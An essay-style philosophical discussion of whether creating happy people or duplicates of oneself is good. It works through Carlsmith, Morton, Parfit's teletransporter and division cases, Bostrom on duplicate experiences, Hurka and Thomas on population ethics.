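In *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar argument from his own case but draws a more modest conclusion. He says he doesn't have the neutrality intuition at all. He imagines a man called Wilbur who has temporary use of a machine that can create Carlsmith in particular. Before deciding, Wilbur looks at the life that would result and sees Carlsmith playing in a high-school band and rolling in autumn leaves, as well as his fears, pains and mistakes. Creating him would take a few slightly unpleasant hours of adjusting instruments and filling out paperwork. If Wilbur walks to a nice café instead, Carlsmith will never live.

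Carlsmith says that if he learned that Wilbur had given up his walk, he would thank Wilbur as solemnly as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would even pay him. It can be hard to feel this way about our parents, who usually wanted a child but couldn't have wanted us in particular. The example avoids this difficulty because Wilbur knows exactly whom he is creating.

Carlsmith then imagines using the machine himself. He can go for a walk or create a man called Michael. He pictures Michael as a child lying face down in the grass, as a young man in love, and as an old man dying of cancer, weeping with gratitude for his life. Carlsmith doesn't feel neutral about this choice. He wants to do something good for Michael, who would care about his own life as much as Carlsmith cares about his. He says he isn't thinking of Michael as a container for more goodness in the world.

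This version avoids some of Hare's problems. Carlsmith says he has a reason to create Michael, but he doesn't claim that he must do so or that he would wrong Michael by going for a walk instead. He also accepts that we may feel more strongly about helping people who already exist. He thinks this contrast gives neutrality its best intuitive support, but that we can explain it by holding that the reason to create people is weaker than the reason to help existing people.

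Someone might object that the machine is misleading. It shows us Michael's life like a film, so we feel as if he already exists and will lose everything if we don't create him. In fact, if we don't create him, nobody will be disappointed. But suppose the machine showed us a child who would suffer horribly for ten years and then die. Nearly all of us would refuse to create this child because of what we had seen, and defenders of neutrality would agree with us. So they can't dismiss what we learn by imagining possible lives. They need to explain why the suffering counts and the happiness doesn't, for example by using Frick's comparison with promises or Roberts's claim about which losses matter.

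Carlsmith suspects that some people find neutrality attractive because they are only moderately keen on being alive, though he admits he doesn't have much evidence for this. This explanation would also be hard to apply to parents who love their lives and their two children but still see no reason to have a third.

Even if Carlsmith is right, his reason to create Michael depends only on how Michael would feel about his own life, not on whether Michael is like him. If the machine could create either Michael or a woman with Ana's temperament who would enjoy life rather less, Carlsmith's reasoning would favour Michael. His reasoning can therefore be used to argue for creating happy people, but not for creating more people like oneself.

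### Morton's example

In his half of Broome and Morton, Adam Morton considers a piece of reasoning very close to Ana's:

1. Given that I exist, I have a good life.
2. Given that I have a good life, my parents did something good when they created me.
3. Given that they did, I would do something good by having a child.

Morton says that this reasoning is fallacious, because it confuses two kinds of conditional good.

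He defines the first kind by looking at the possible situations most like ours in which some condition holds. One thing is better than another on that condition if it is better in those situations. So when we ask what is good given that Ana exists, we consider only situations that include her. We may find that it is better for her life to go well than badly. But she exists in all these situations, so we haven't yet compared any of them with one in which she was never born.

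The second line needs that comparison. Morton thinks that outcomes with different populations are incomparable until somebody chooses a benchmark. With the second kind of conditional good, people can use a past choice as their benchmark if they still endorse it. He imagines a couple whose child has died and who are wondering whether to have another. They may think that if having a child was worth doing once, it is worth doing again.

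The couple's reasoning is fine, but it starts from their endorsement of the earlier decision, not just from the fact that their child had a good life. Ana could endorse her parents' decision in the same way, which would give her a benchmark for her own. But the first line doesn't require her to endorse it. She could think that her life is going very well and that her parents' decision was neither good nor bad.

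Morton's diagnosis depends on his view that these outcomes are incomparable. On the total view, Ana's parents did make the world better by creating someone with a good life, and Ana would too if her child had a good life. But this reasoning doesn't need the first two lines of her argument.

### Did existing benefit Ana?

The second line would be easier to defend if Ana's parents had benefited her by creating her. Like Narveson, Broome denies that being created made her better off than she would otherwise have been. Hare's thought experiment makes this easy to forget, because he asks us to imagine taking a turn in which we get no life, as if we would be there to miss it.

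Derek Parfit gives the best-known argument on the other side in Appendix G of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He says that if saving someone's life just after it has started benefits him, we needn't deny that starting it benefited him too. The usual objection is that we benefit people only if we do what is better for them. Parfit thinks we can reject this requirement in the case of creating someone. Being created would then be what McMahan calls a noncomparative benefit.

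The requirement is useful in ordinary cases. If I give you a pill that the nurse was about to give you anyway, I haven't done you much good. But we can't apply the requirement to Ana's birth, because if she hadn't been born, nothing could have gone well or badly for her. Parfit's argument is therefore a good defence of the claim that her parents benefited her. It doesn't show that, before she existed, they had a reason to give her this benefit, and Frick could accept the argument without changing his mind about procreation.

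Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz go further than Parfit. They hold that existing can be better for Ana than never existing, although it wouldn't have been worse for her if she had never existed. To explain this, they imagine a guardian angel who cares only about Ana. If the angel ought to prefer, for Ana's sake, that she exists, then existing is better for her. This comparison relates Ana to two possible outcomes, so it requires her to exist. She does exist, but if she never had, neither outcome could have been better or worse for her.

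Krister Bykvist objects that whether one outcome is better for someone than another shouldn't depend on which outcome comes about. If existing is better for Ana than never existing, this should be true even if she never exists. But it can't be, because there would then be no Ana for existing to be better for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can reply that many other relations also hold only if the people they relate exist, just as Ben is taller than his son only if he has a son.

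Some critics object that "better for" compares two lives, and that never existing isn't a life with a welfare level of 0, just as having no car isn't having a car that is travelling at 0 miles per hour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz avoid this objection because their angel compares outcomes rather than lives. But we may wonder whether the angel prefers that Ana exist for her sake or because it is fond of her.

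Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view would allow Ana to thank her parents for something that was better for her, but not to say that a couple who choose to remain childless have done something worse for their possible child. Hare, by contrast, thinks that the first judgement leads to the second. If it makes sense to say that Nixon did right to resign, it makes sense to say that he would have done wrong not to. Since people thank God and their parents for creating them, Hare concludes that we can also say that their parents would have done less well by them if they hadn't created them.

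Existing and never existing may instead be incomparable for a person. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) mentions this belief as one motive for the view that changes in population make outcomes incomparable, but argues against that view. The problem can be seen in a case where a coin toss decides which of two possible children will exist.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
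| First | Both children exist, each at 10 | Neither exists |
| Second | Only Ivy exists, at 11 | Only Jack exists, at 11 |

In both lotteries, each child has an even chance of existing. But if they exist, they will be slightly better off in the second, so it seems better for each of them, and we might expect it to be better overall. Yet the second lottery always produces one child, while the first produces two or none. If these differences in number make the outcomes incomparable, and the slightly better life isn't enough to change this, then no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first. It is then hard to see how the second could be the better lottery.

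This argument challenges Morton without assuming that existing is better for anyone than not existing. He could deny that a lottery that is better for each possible child must be better overall. But he would then have to explain why we shouldn't choose that lottery for the children's sake.

Velleman's *Persons in Prospect*, another chapter of *Beyond Price*, takes the more extreme position that future people can't be harmed or benefited in the way that matters, even if the same people will exist whatever we do. When Velleman remembers visiting the Empire State Building at the age of six, he can think of that boy as "me" because the memory comes from the boy's own experience. He thinks this kind of link is what matters in survival. But no memory or other message can pass from one possible future to another. He denies that our failure to ban nuclear weapons would harm the victims of a nuclear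 war in 2150 in this sense, even if they would have existed without the weapons.

This is difficult to accept. Morton discusses Joel Feinberg's example of someone who plants a bomb that will explode seven years later in a class of five-year-olds. The children don't exist when he plants it, but they will exist whatever he does, and the bomb will shorten their lives. Most of us would say that he harms them. So we have good reason to compare how a person's life would go in two futures, as long as the person exists in both. Broome, Parfit, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what we can say when the person exists in only one.

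### Being glad afterwards

Even if Ana's parents did benefit her and all three of them are glad she was born, it doesn't follow that her parents had a good reason to have her. We often tell ourselves to do something because we'll be glad we did it, and this is usually sensible when we don't feel like going to the dentist. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this reasoning can go wrong even if we are right that we will be glad and our gladness will be reasonable.

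One of Harman's examples is about parents who could give their deaf baby the ability to hear. They expect that if they don't, they will love him as he is, deaf, and be glad they didn't make him into a very different person. They may be right, but this isn't a good reason to refuse the treatment, because they would probably be just as glad to have the hearing child they would come to love. Harman thinks it can be reasonable to prefer what we have become attached to, even if something else would have been better.

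Expecting to be glad about a child doesn't show that a couple should have one if they would also be glad of a life without children. Prospective parents often hear that nobody regrets having children, but even if this were true, they would also need to know how they would feel if they didn't have any. They might spend those years travelling and make friends whom they couldn't imagine life without.

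In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace discusses Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby, although she could wait and give a later child a much better start in life. Once her son is born, she loves him and can't wish that he had never existed. Wallace thinks she therefore can't wholeheartedly regret her decision either, since her son wouldn't exist without it. But the decision was unjustified when she made it and remains unjustified.

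Wallace thinks that if we are glad without reservation that we exist, we are committed to affirming whatever made our existence possible. Suppose Ana is glad in this way, and her grandparents met as refugees from a war. On his view, she is committed to affirming the war too. Wallace finds this disturbing, because the war is not worth affirming. It is also a problem for anyone who infers from Ana's good life that the events leading to it were good.

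Perhaps Ana can avoid this by being glad that she exists while still wishing that the war had never happened. These attitudes conflict, since she can't have both things she wants, but that doesn't show that she is confused. She may be responding properly both to her own life and to what the war did to other people.

Velleman defends a similar idea about the fourteen-year-old in a later part of "Persons in Prospect". Before the birth, she can think of her son only under a description, such as "the child I would have if I became pregnant now". Afterwards she knows and loves this particular boy. She can still believe that girls her age shouldn't have babies and also be glad that he was born. She doesn't have to correct her earlier judgement, because her love depends on knowing him, which wasn't possible before he existed.

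If Velleman is right, there is something misleading about Carlsmith's machine. It lets us get to know Michael before he exists, or at least feel as if we do, so we make the decision with something like the love that parents normally feel afterwards. Carlsmith could answer that this is an advantage, because we usually choose better when we know more. But knowing what Michael's life would be like is different from being attached to him, and only the first gives us information that a couple without the machine lacks.

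### Only people who exist can tell us

All the gladness discussed so far comes from people who exist. Relying on it may look like the mistake of asking only lottery winners whether buying a ticket is a good idea, when the losers would give a different answer.

The comparison with asking only lottery winners isn't quite fair. Losing tickets leave people poorer, so if we ask only the winners, we miss people who could report a loss. But when we ask only people who exist, we don't miss anyone who has found never existing better or worse.

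Nobody can compare existing with never existing in the way that someone who has lived in two cities can compare them. If Ana says she is glad to be alive, she can describe her friends, her garden and the years she hopes to have, but not what never existing would have been like, because it wouldn't have been like anything. So her gladness is good evidence that her life is good for her, but it doesn't settle whether her life is better for her than never existing.

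The evidence also has more ordinary gaps. Babies who die after a short and painful illness can't tell us whether they were glad to have been born, and people in despair may not answer surveys. Others may say they are glad because they find it too painful to say otherwise. These gaps could make us too optimistic about how a new life will go, which is a reason to look for better evidence, such as what doctors know about an inherited disease.

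Suppose the couple have allowed for all this and find that about ninety-five out of a hundred people in circumstances like their child's are glad to be alive. They can reasonably conclude that their child would probably be glad too, and they don't need to hear from anyone who was never born. Carlsmith would count this as a reason to have the child, while Frick, even if he accepted the same survey results, would say that it only removes a reason against having one.

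## Making a duplicate of oneself

If a machine could copy Ana exactly, the new person would have her memories, her temperament and her love of gardening from the start, whereas a child of hers would have some of her features and many of its own. Duplication is the most literal meaning of "more of me", and it should be the easiest case for the quantity step, since the duplicate would have everything that makes Ana valuable, unless her value depends on her history, as the value of Lincoln's pen does.

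### The teletransporter

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a machine that sends people to Mars. A Scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the information to Mars, where a Replicator uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like the old ones. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the green button on Earth and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this would be the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller dies when he presses the button and his Replica is someone else.

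Later in the story, a New Scanner records the traveller without destroying him. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth and talks to his Replica by video. But the machine has damaged his heart, and he will die within days, while the Replica will live for another forty years. The Replica promises to care for his wife and children and to finish his book. In this version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, it is hard to believe that the Replica is the traveller, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

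Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and the traveller and his Replica likewise seem to be two people. When we ask whether we will survive, we usually want to know whether somebody in the future will be the very same person as us, not whether somebody will be exactly like us. Parfit thinks being the very same person matters much less than we suppose.

### One person becomes two

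His argument first appeared in Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971). It uses an operation imagined by David Wiggins, in which a surgeon divides someone's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have the original person's character and seem to remember his life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I would survive if the surgeon moved my whole brain into another body.
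2. People have survived the loss of half their brain. So I would also survive if the surgeon moved one half successfully and destroyed the other.
3. If he moves the other half successfully too, this doesn't change my relation to the person who has the first half.
4. So my relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in survival.

Each half of this operation succeeded, so if I regarded it as death, I would have to answer Parfit's question, "How could a double success be a failure?" Yet I can't be the same person as both of the resulting people, because they are two different people, and it would be arbitrary to say that I am one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits of character. Normally only one future person is continuous with me in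 this way, so we don't notice that there can be continuity without identity.

To apply this to the teletransporter, we need the further claim that the cause of the continuity doesn't matter. Parfit (1993) points out that the argument from division doesn't depend on this claim. Peter Unger, for example, thinks that what matters is the survival of enough of one's brain. He could accept that division is as good as survival, because each resulting person gets half the brain, and still refuse to enter the teletransporter.

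### Is surviving twice better than surviving once?

Even if a duplicate would give me what I want from going on living, two successors wouldn't necessarily give me twice as much of it. Suppose Ana's body is failing, and a surgeon can transplant each half of her brain into a new body. Each transplant has a 70 per cent chance of success, whatever happens to the other. She can ask him to transplant one half and destroy the other, or to transplant both. If surviving as one person is worth 10 to her, the expected values are as follows.

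| Worth of surviving as two people | Transplant one half | Transplant both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because division is death | 7 | 4.2 |
| 10, the same as surviving as one | 7 | 9.1 |
| 20, twice as much | 7 | 14 |

If division is death, Ana should ask the surgeon to destroy half her brain so that both transplants can't succeed. This is very hard to believe, so the example supports Parfit. But she should choose both transplants whether surviving as two people is worth 10 or 20, so her choice may show only that she wants a spare in case one transplant fails.

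*Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit's chapter on division, suggests that having two successors could be better than having one. Parfit compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that would double one's years of life as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time. Division could also allow a person to have two careers, with one successor becoming a novelist and the other a philosopher, each proud of the other's success.

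But he also gives reasons to think that division would be slightly worse than ordinary survival. Both successors would want to write the book he is planning, but it would be pointless for both to write it. The woman he loves couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. He is willing to accept either view, since he is arguing only that my relation to a future person can't lose most of its value just because I have the same relation to somebody else.

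That claim is about my relation to each successor, and we can't tell from it how to add the two together. If Ana wants to see her sister's wedding, one successor at the wedding is enough, but if she wants as many happy years as possible in lives continuous with hers, two are better than one. The comparison with the drug doesn't settle which of these desires is more like the wish to go on living. Someone who lives for an extra forty years can remember and build on the earlier ones, but neither of two successors can remember what the other has done since the division.

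### Lewis's two people

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis tried to show that we don't have to choose between continuity and identity. He thought of a person as a series of stages. On his account, there were two people all along, who shared their stages until the operation, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. We would ordinarily count them as one before the operation, because everything that has happened to one has also happened to the other. Two stages are then psychologically continuous exactly when they belong to the same person.

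Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replies that this isn't enough. Call the two people Left Ana and Right Ana. Before the operation, Left Ana's present stage is continuous with Right Ana's later life. If continuity is what matters, Right Ana's later life gives Left Ana what matters in survival, even though it isn't Left Ana's life. So there can still be continuity without identity. Parfit also finds it strange to count an ordinary person as two because of what will happen to her later. He compares this to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

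If Lewis is right, dividing Ana doesn't add a person to the world, because both people have existed since her birth. To add up the value of their lives, we have to avoid counting the shared years twice. Suppose Ana divides at forty, both successors live for thirty more years, and every year is worth 1. The two people live for seventy years each, which makes 140, but they share the first forty, so there are only 100 years of experience. If we accepted the higher total, dividing Ana would make her childhood count twice as much.

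### The Replica forty years later

Parfit thinks that on the Branch Line, the traveller's relation to his Replica contains almost everything that matters, and that it makes little difference that they are both alive for a few days. To support this, he describes a sleeping pill he has taken. It can leave him awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half of that hour the next day. If he makes a decision in that half-hour, he has to write himself a letter about it, as if to somebody else. The traveller's Replica likewise won't remember the traveller's last few days.

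Parfit agrees that a longer overlap would matter. Suppose an old man is dying, and a Replica made forty years ago will outlive him. Parfit says this is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival, because the Replica has lived his own life since then.

Velleman discusses this example in *Persons in Prospect*. He thinks Parfit's reason must be that the Replica no longer has the beliefs and intentions he would need to carry on the old man's life. The Replica could have finished the book the man was writing when they separated, but he can't finish the one the man is writing now. According to Velleman, this confuses the question of whether someone will continue what I value in my life with the question of whether I have reason to care about him as I care about myself. A devoted student might continue my work, but that wouldn't give me reason to dread the student's toothache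 as my own.

In Velleman's view, the important change happens as soon as the two men separate. Both can remember the life before the scan from the inside, but neither can inherit a memory of what the other does afterwards. The old man has to think of the Replica as "him", even when the Replica is ten minutes old and the two are still almost exactly alike.

The sleeping pill is a problem for this view. Unless Parfit writes a letter, what he thinks in the forgotten half-hour doesn't reach the man who wakes up in the morning. Velleman's account seems to imply that Parfit is then no better connected to that man than the traveller is to his Replica. Most people who took the pill would still expect to wake up the next day, and would care how they felt when they did.

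### Good relative to which of them?

If Ana's existence is good relative to Ana, we might expect her duplicate's existence to be good relative to Ana too. But this may depend on the time from which we judge it. Parfit says that if continuity is what matters, we need a notion of what is best from someone's present point of view, as opposed to their point of view at other times.

Suppose the New Scanner will copy Ana without harming her, and afterwards there will be one course of the treatment that gives twenty more good years. The table is based on the assumption that Ana has special reason to care about anyone who will be psychologically continuous with her as she is now.

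| | Ana on Earth is treated | The duplicate on Mars is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to Ana before the scan | 5 | 5 |
| Relative to Ana on Earth afterwards | 5 | 1 |
| Relative to the duplicate afterwards | 1 | 5 |

Before the scan, Ana has no reason to favour one woman over the other. Afterwards, the two women disagree just as Ana and Ben did. Neither can defend her preference by saying that she is kinder or more gifted, because they are equal in both respects. So a woman can have special reason to favour her own life even when she knows it is no more valuable than someone else's. This makes it even harder to take the standpoint step, from what is good relative to her to what is good in itself.

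We could question the assumption behind the table. Parfit's Extreme Claim is that if our survival consists only in physical and psychological continuity, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. His Moderate Claim is that continuity does give us such a reason. He thinks both claims are defensible and doesn't know of an argument that refutes either. So someone who agrees that having a duplicate is as good as ordinary survival could still conclude that neither gives her what she had hoped for.

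People who think that identity is a further fact, such as the continued existence of a soul, may reject the first row. Parfit gives them an argument about division. Suppose I will divide into two people, Lefty and Righty, and I will be Righty. After the operation, the woman I love may believe Lefty when he claims to be me, so I could rationally hope that he soon dies. If I could rationally hope for this then, I can rationally hope for it now, so I have no reason to be specially concerned about Lefty. But someone who makes value relative to times needn't accept the inference from then to now. As the table shows, Ana's reasons may change when she and her duplicate separate.

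### Do two identical brains have two experiences?

A doctor who is neither Ana nor her duplicate may want to know whether it is better in itself that both of them exist. If only experiences are valuable, the doctor first has to know how many experiences there are.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that are exactly alike, down to the atoms. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two experiences, which feel exactly the same. According to Unification, there is only one, which both brains produce. He gives several arguments for Duplication:

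- **Pain.** If Unification were true, we wouldn't add any pain to the world by copying a brain in agony. Torturing someone might also do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else.
- **An infinite universe.** The universe may well be infinite, and if so, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, whatever we do. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure at all.
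- **Evidence.** In such a universe, some observers will wrongly measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 kelvin instead of 2.7. We can trust the usual reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if exactly similar experiences count as one, the right answer need not be more common.
- **Distant brains.** Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight and stop at 10:34, depending on whether there was a matching brain in a faraway galaxy.

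Bostrom considers ethics in working out how many experiences there are because he thinks the question gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence. This may still seem backwards, like choosing the answer that would be morally convenient. A believer in Unification could accept the consequences and call them surprising. But she would still have to explain how a brain in another galaxy could prevent mine from adding an experience, which is difficult whatever we think about ethics.

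Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with an example in which two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one at a time, until each brain consists of the other's original matter. Zuboff seems to argue that you never moved across the table, yet you ended up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom answers that we can describe the brains as having changed places or exchanged matter, but either way there were two experiences throughout.

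Bostrom also asks when the second experience begins, assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines slicing such a computer lengthwise into two, wire by wire. Drawing an imaginary line down each wire changes nothing, and neither does pulling the halves apart once they are insulated from each other. So the second experience must begin when someone inserts the insulation, because only then could each half go on computing independently if the other received different signals. If the parts are unreliable, he thinks there can even be a fractional number of experiences.

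### What would the second Ana add?

Suppose the rest of Ana's life is worth 10, and her duplicate lives in surroundings so similar that their experiences always match. The value of the two lives together depends on how we count them.

| View | Total |
|---|---|
| There is one experience at a time | 10 |
| There are one and a half experiences at a time | 15 |
| There are two, but the second life counts for half | 15 |
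| There are two, and both lives count in full | 20 |

In "Value and Population Size" (1983), Thomas Hurka proposed that adding a happy person matters more when there are few people than when there are many. The third row illustrates this by supposing that Ana is the only person in the world and that each added life counts half as much as the one before. The total is the same as for one and a half experiences, but on Hurka's view there are two complete lives, and the second adds less value because there is already somebody else.

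Hurka's discount applies equally to duplicates and strangers. A stranger with a life worth 10 would also bring the total to 15. If there were already ten people with lives worth 10, an eleventh would add less than 0.01, whether she was a duplicate or a stranger. So if we think a second Ana would be worth less than a stranger because we already have one Ana, we need another premise, perhaps that variety is valuable. This is plausible for a library, where a second copy of a book usually adds less than a different book. But if Ana and her duplicate both had a migraine, few of us would say the duplicate's mattered less because Ana's was just like it.

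In practice, the two women would hardly ever have matching experiences. Suppose their lives match for the first tenth and then differ. Even if Unification is true, the total value is 19, with 1 for the shared part and 9 for each separate part. A duplicate who woke up on Mars would see something new as soon as she opened her eyes, so the total would be even closer to 20.

To get 20, we also have to assume that we can add the values of the two women's lives together. A hedonist will say that we can. Korsgaard would say that each life is good for the woman who lives it, and that nobody gets 20. All we know from the duplication is that there are two sets of experiences.

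Parfit discusses Bernard Williams's suggestion that many Replicas of a woman, Mary Smith, would be instances of one "person-type", just as many performances can be instances of one opera. An opera lover may go to a poor local production of *Figaro* rather than none at all. Someone who loved the person-type might likewise visit whichever Mary Smith lived nearby, even if she was rather run-down. Williams found this disturbing, and Parfit agrees that living among many Replicas would threaten much of what we value.

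If the valuable thing is the type, a second Ana doesn't give us more of it, just as a second performance doesn't give us another opera. If the valuable things are the individual women, the duplicate is as valuable as Ana, but she is a different woman rather than more of Ana. We would then have to defend the quantity step in the same way as for a child or a stranger.

The question would become more pressing if copying were easy. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that minds running on computers could multiply by copying much faster than humans have children. If every copy counts in full, we might have to decide in practice whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

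Parfit later tried to avoid that conclusion without discounting anyone. He suggested that good lives have "non-diminishing value", but that many excellent lives would be better than any number of much poorer ones. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that these claims conflict. His argument applies to copies as follows:

1. One option is certain to produce ten million copies with barely good lives. The other will produce only one million of them, except for a tiny chance that it will produce many excellent lives instead. If the chance is small enough, the first option is better.
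2. Suppose it is better even when the chance is one in a hundred. Then replacing the million copies with the excellent lives can't be a million times as great an improvement as adding nine million copies.
3. If the value of each life doesn't diminish, adding enough copies would be more than a million times as great an improvement as adding nine million.
4. So some number of copies with barely good lives would be better than the excellent lives.

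Parfit could reject the first step and say that even the smallest chance of the excellent lives is worth taking. But he would then have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of them to nine million extra lives that are almost certain to be good.

### Adding up lives when identity isn't what matters

Philosophers who compare populations usually start with how well each person's whole life goes. Thomas points out that this conflicts with the idea that what matters is psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. If I am only weakly connected to myself at ninety, a total for my whole life may leave out a difference that matters. Thomas connects this with McMahan's view that we have a weaker interest in a future we are less connected to. He suggests that this view and the neutrality intuition face the same problems once we restate neutrality in terms of connectedness.

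On the ordinary version of neutrality, twenty more years for Ana would benefit someone who exists, while her duplicate's years would merely add a person. On a version based on connectedness, the duplicate's first years would look like a benefit to Ana, because they would be as closely connected to Ana as she was before the scan as her own next years are. Her own life at ninety might be so weakly connected to her that we should be partly neutral about it, as we are about a new baby's life.

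Someone who is neutral about having children might then have a reason to make duplicates. Ana already exists and could complain that without the scan she has one future instead of two, even though not making the duplicate leaves no disappointed woman on Mars, just as a couple's decision not to conceive leaves no disappointed child. Whether this is a loss to Ana depends on whether she wanted a second future or only a backup for the first.
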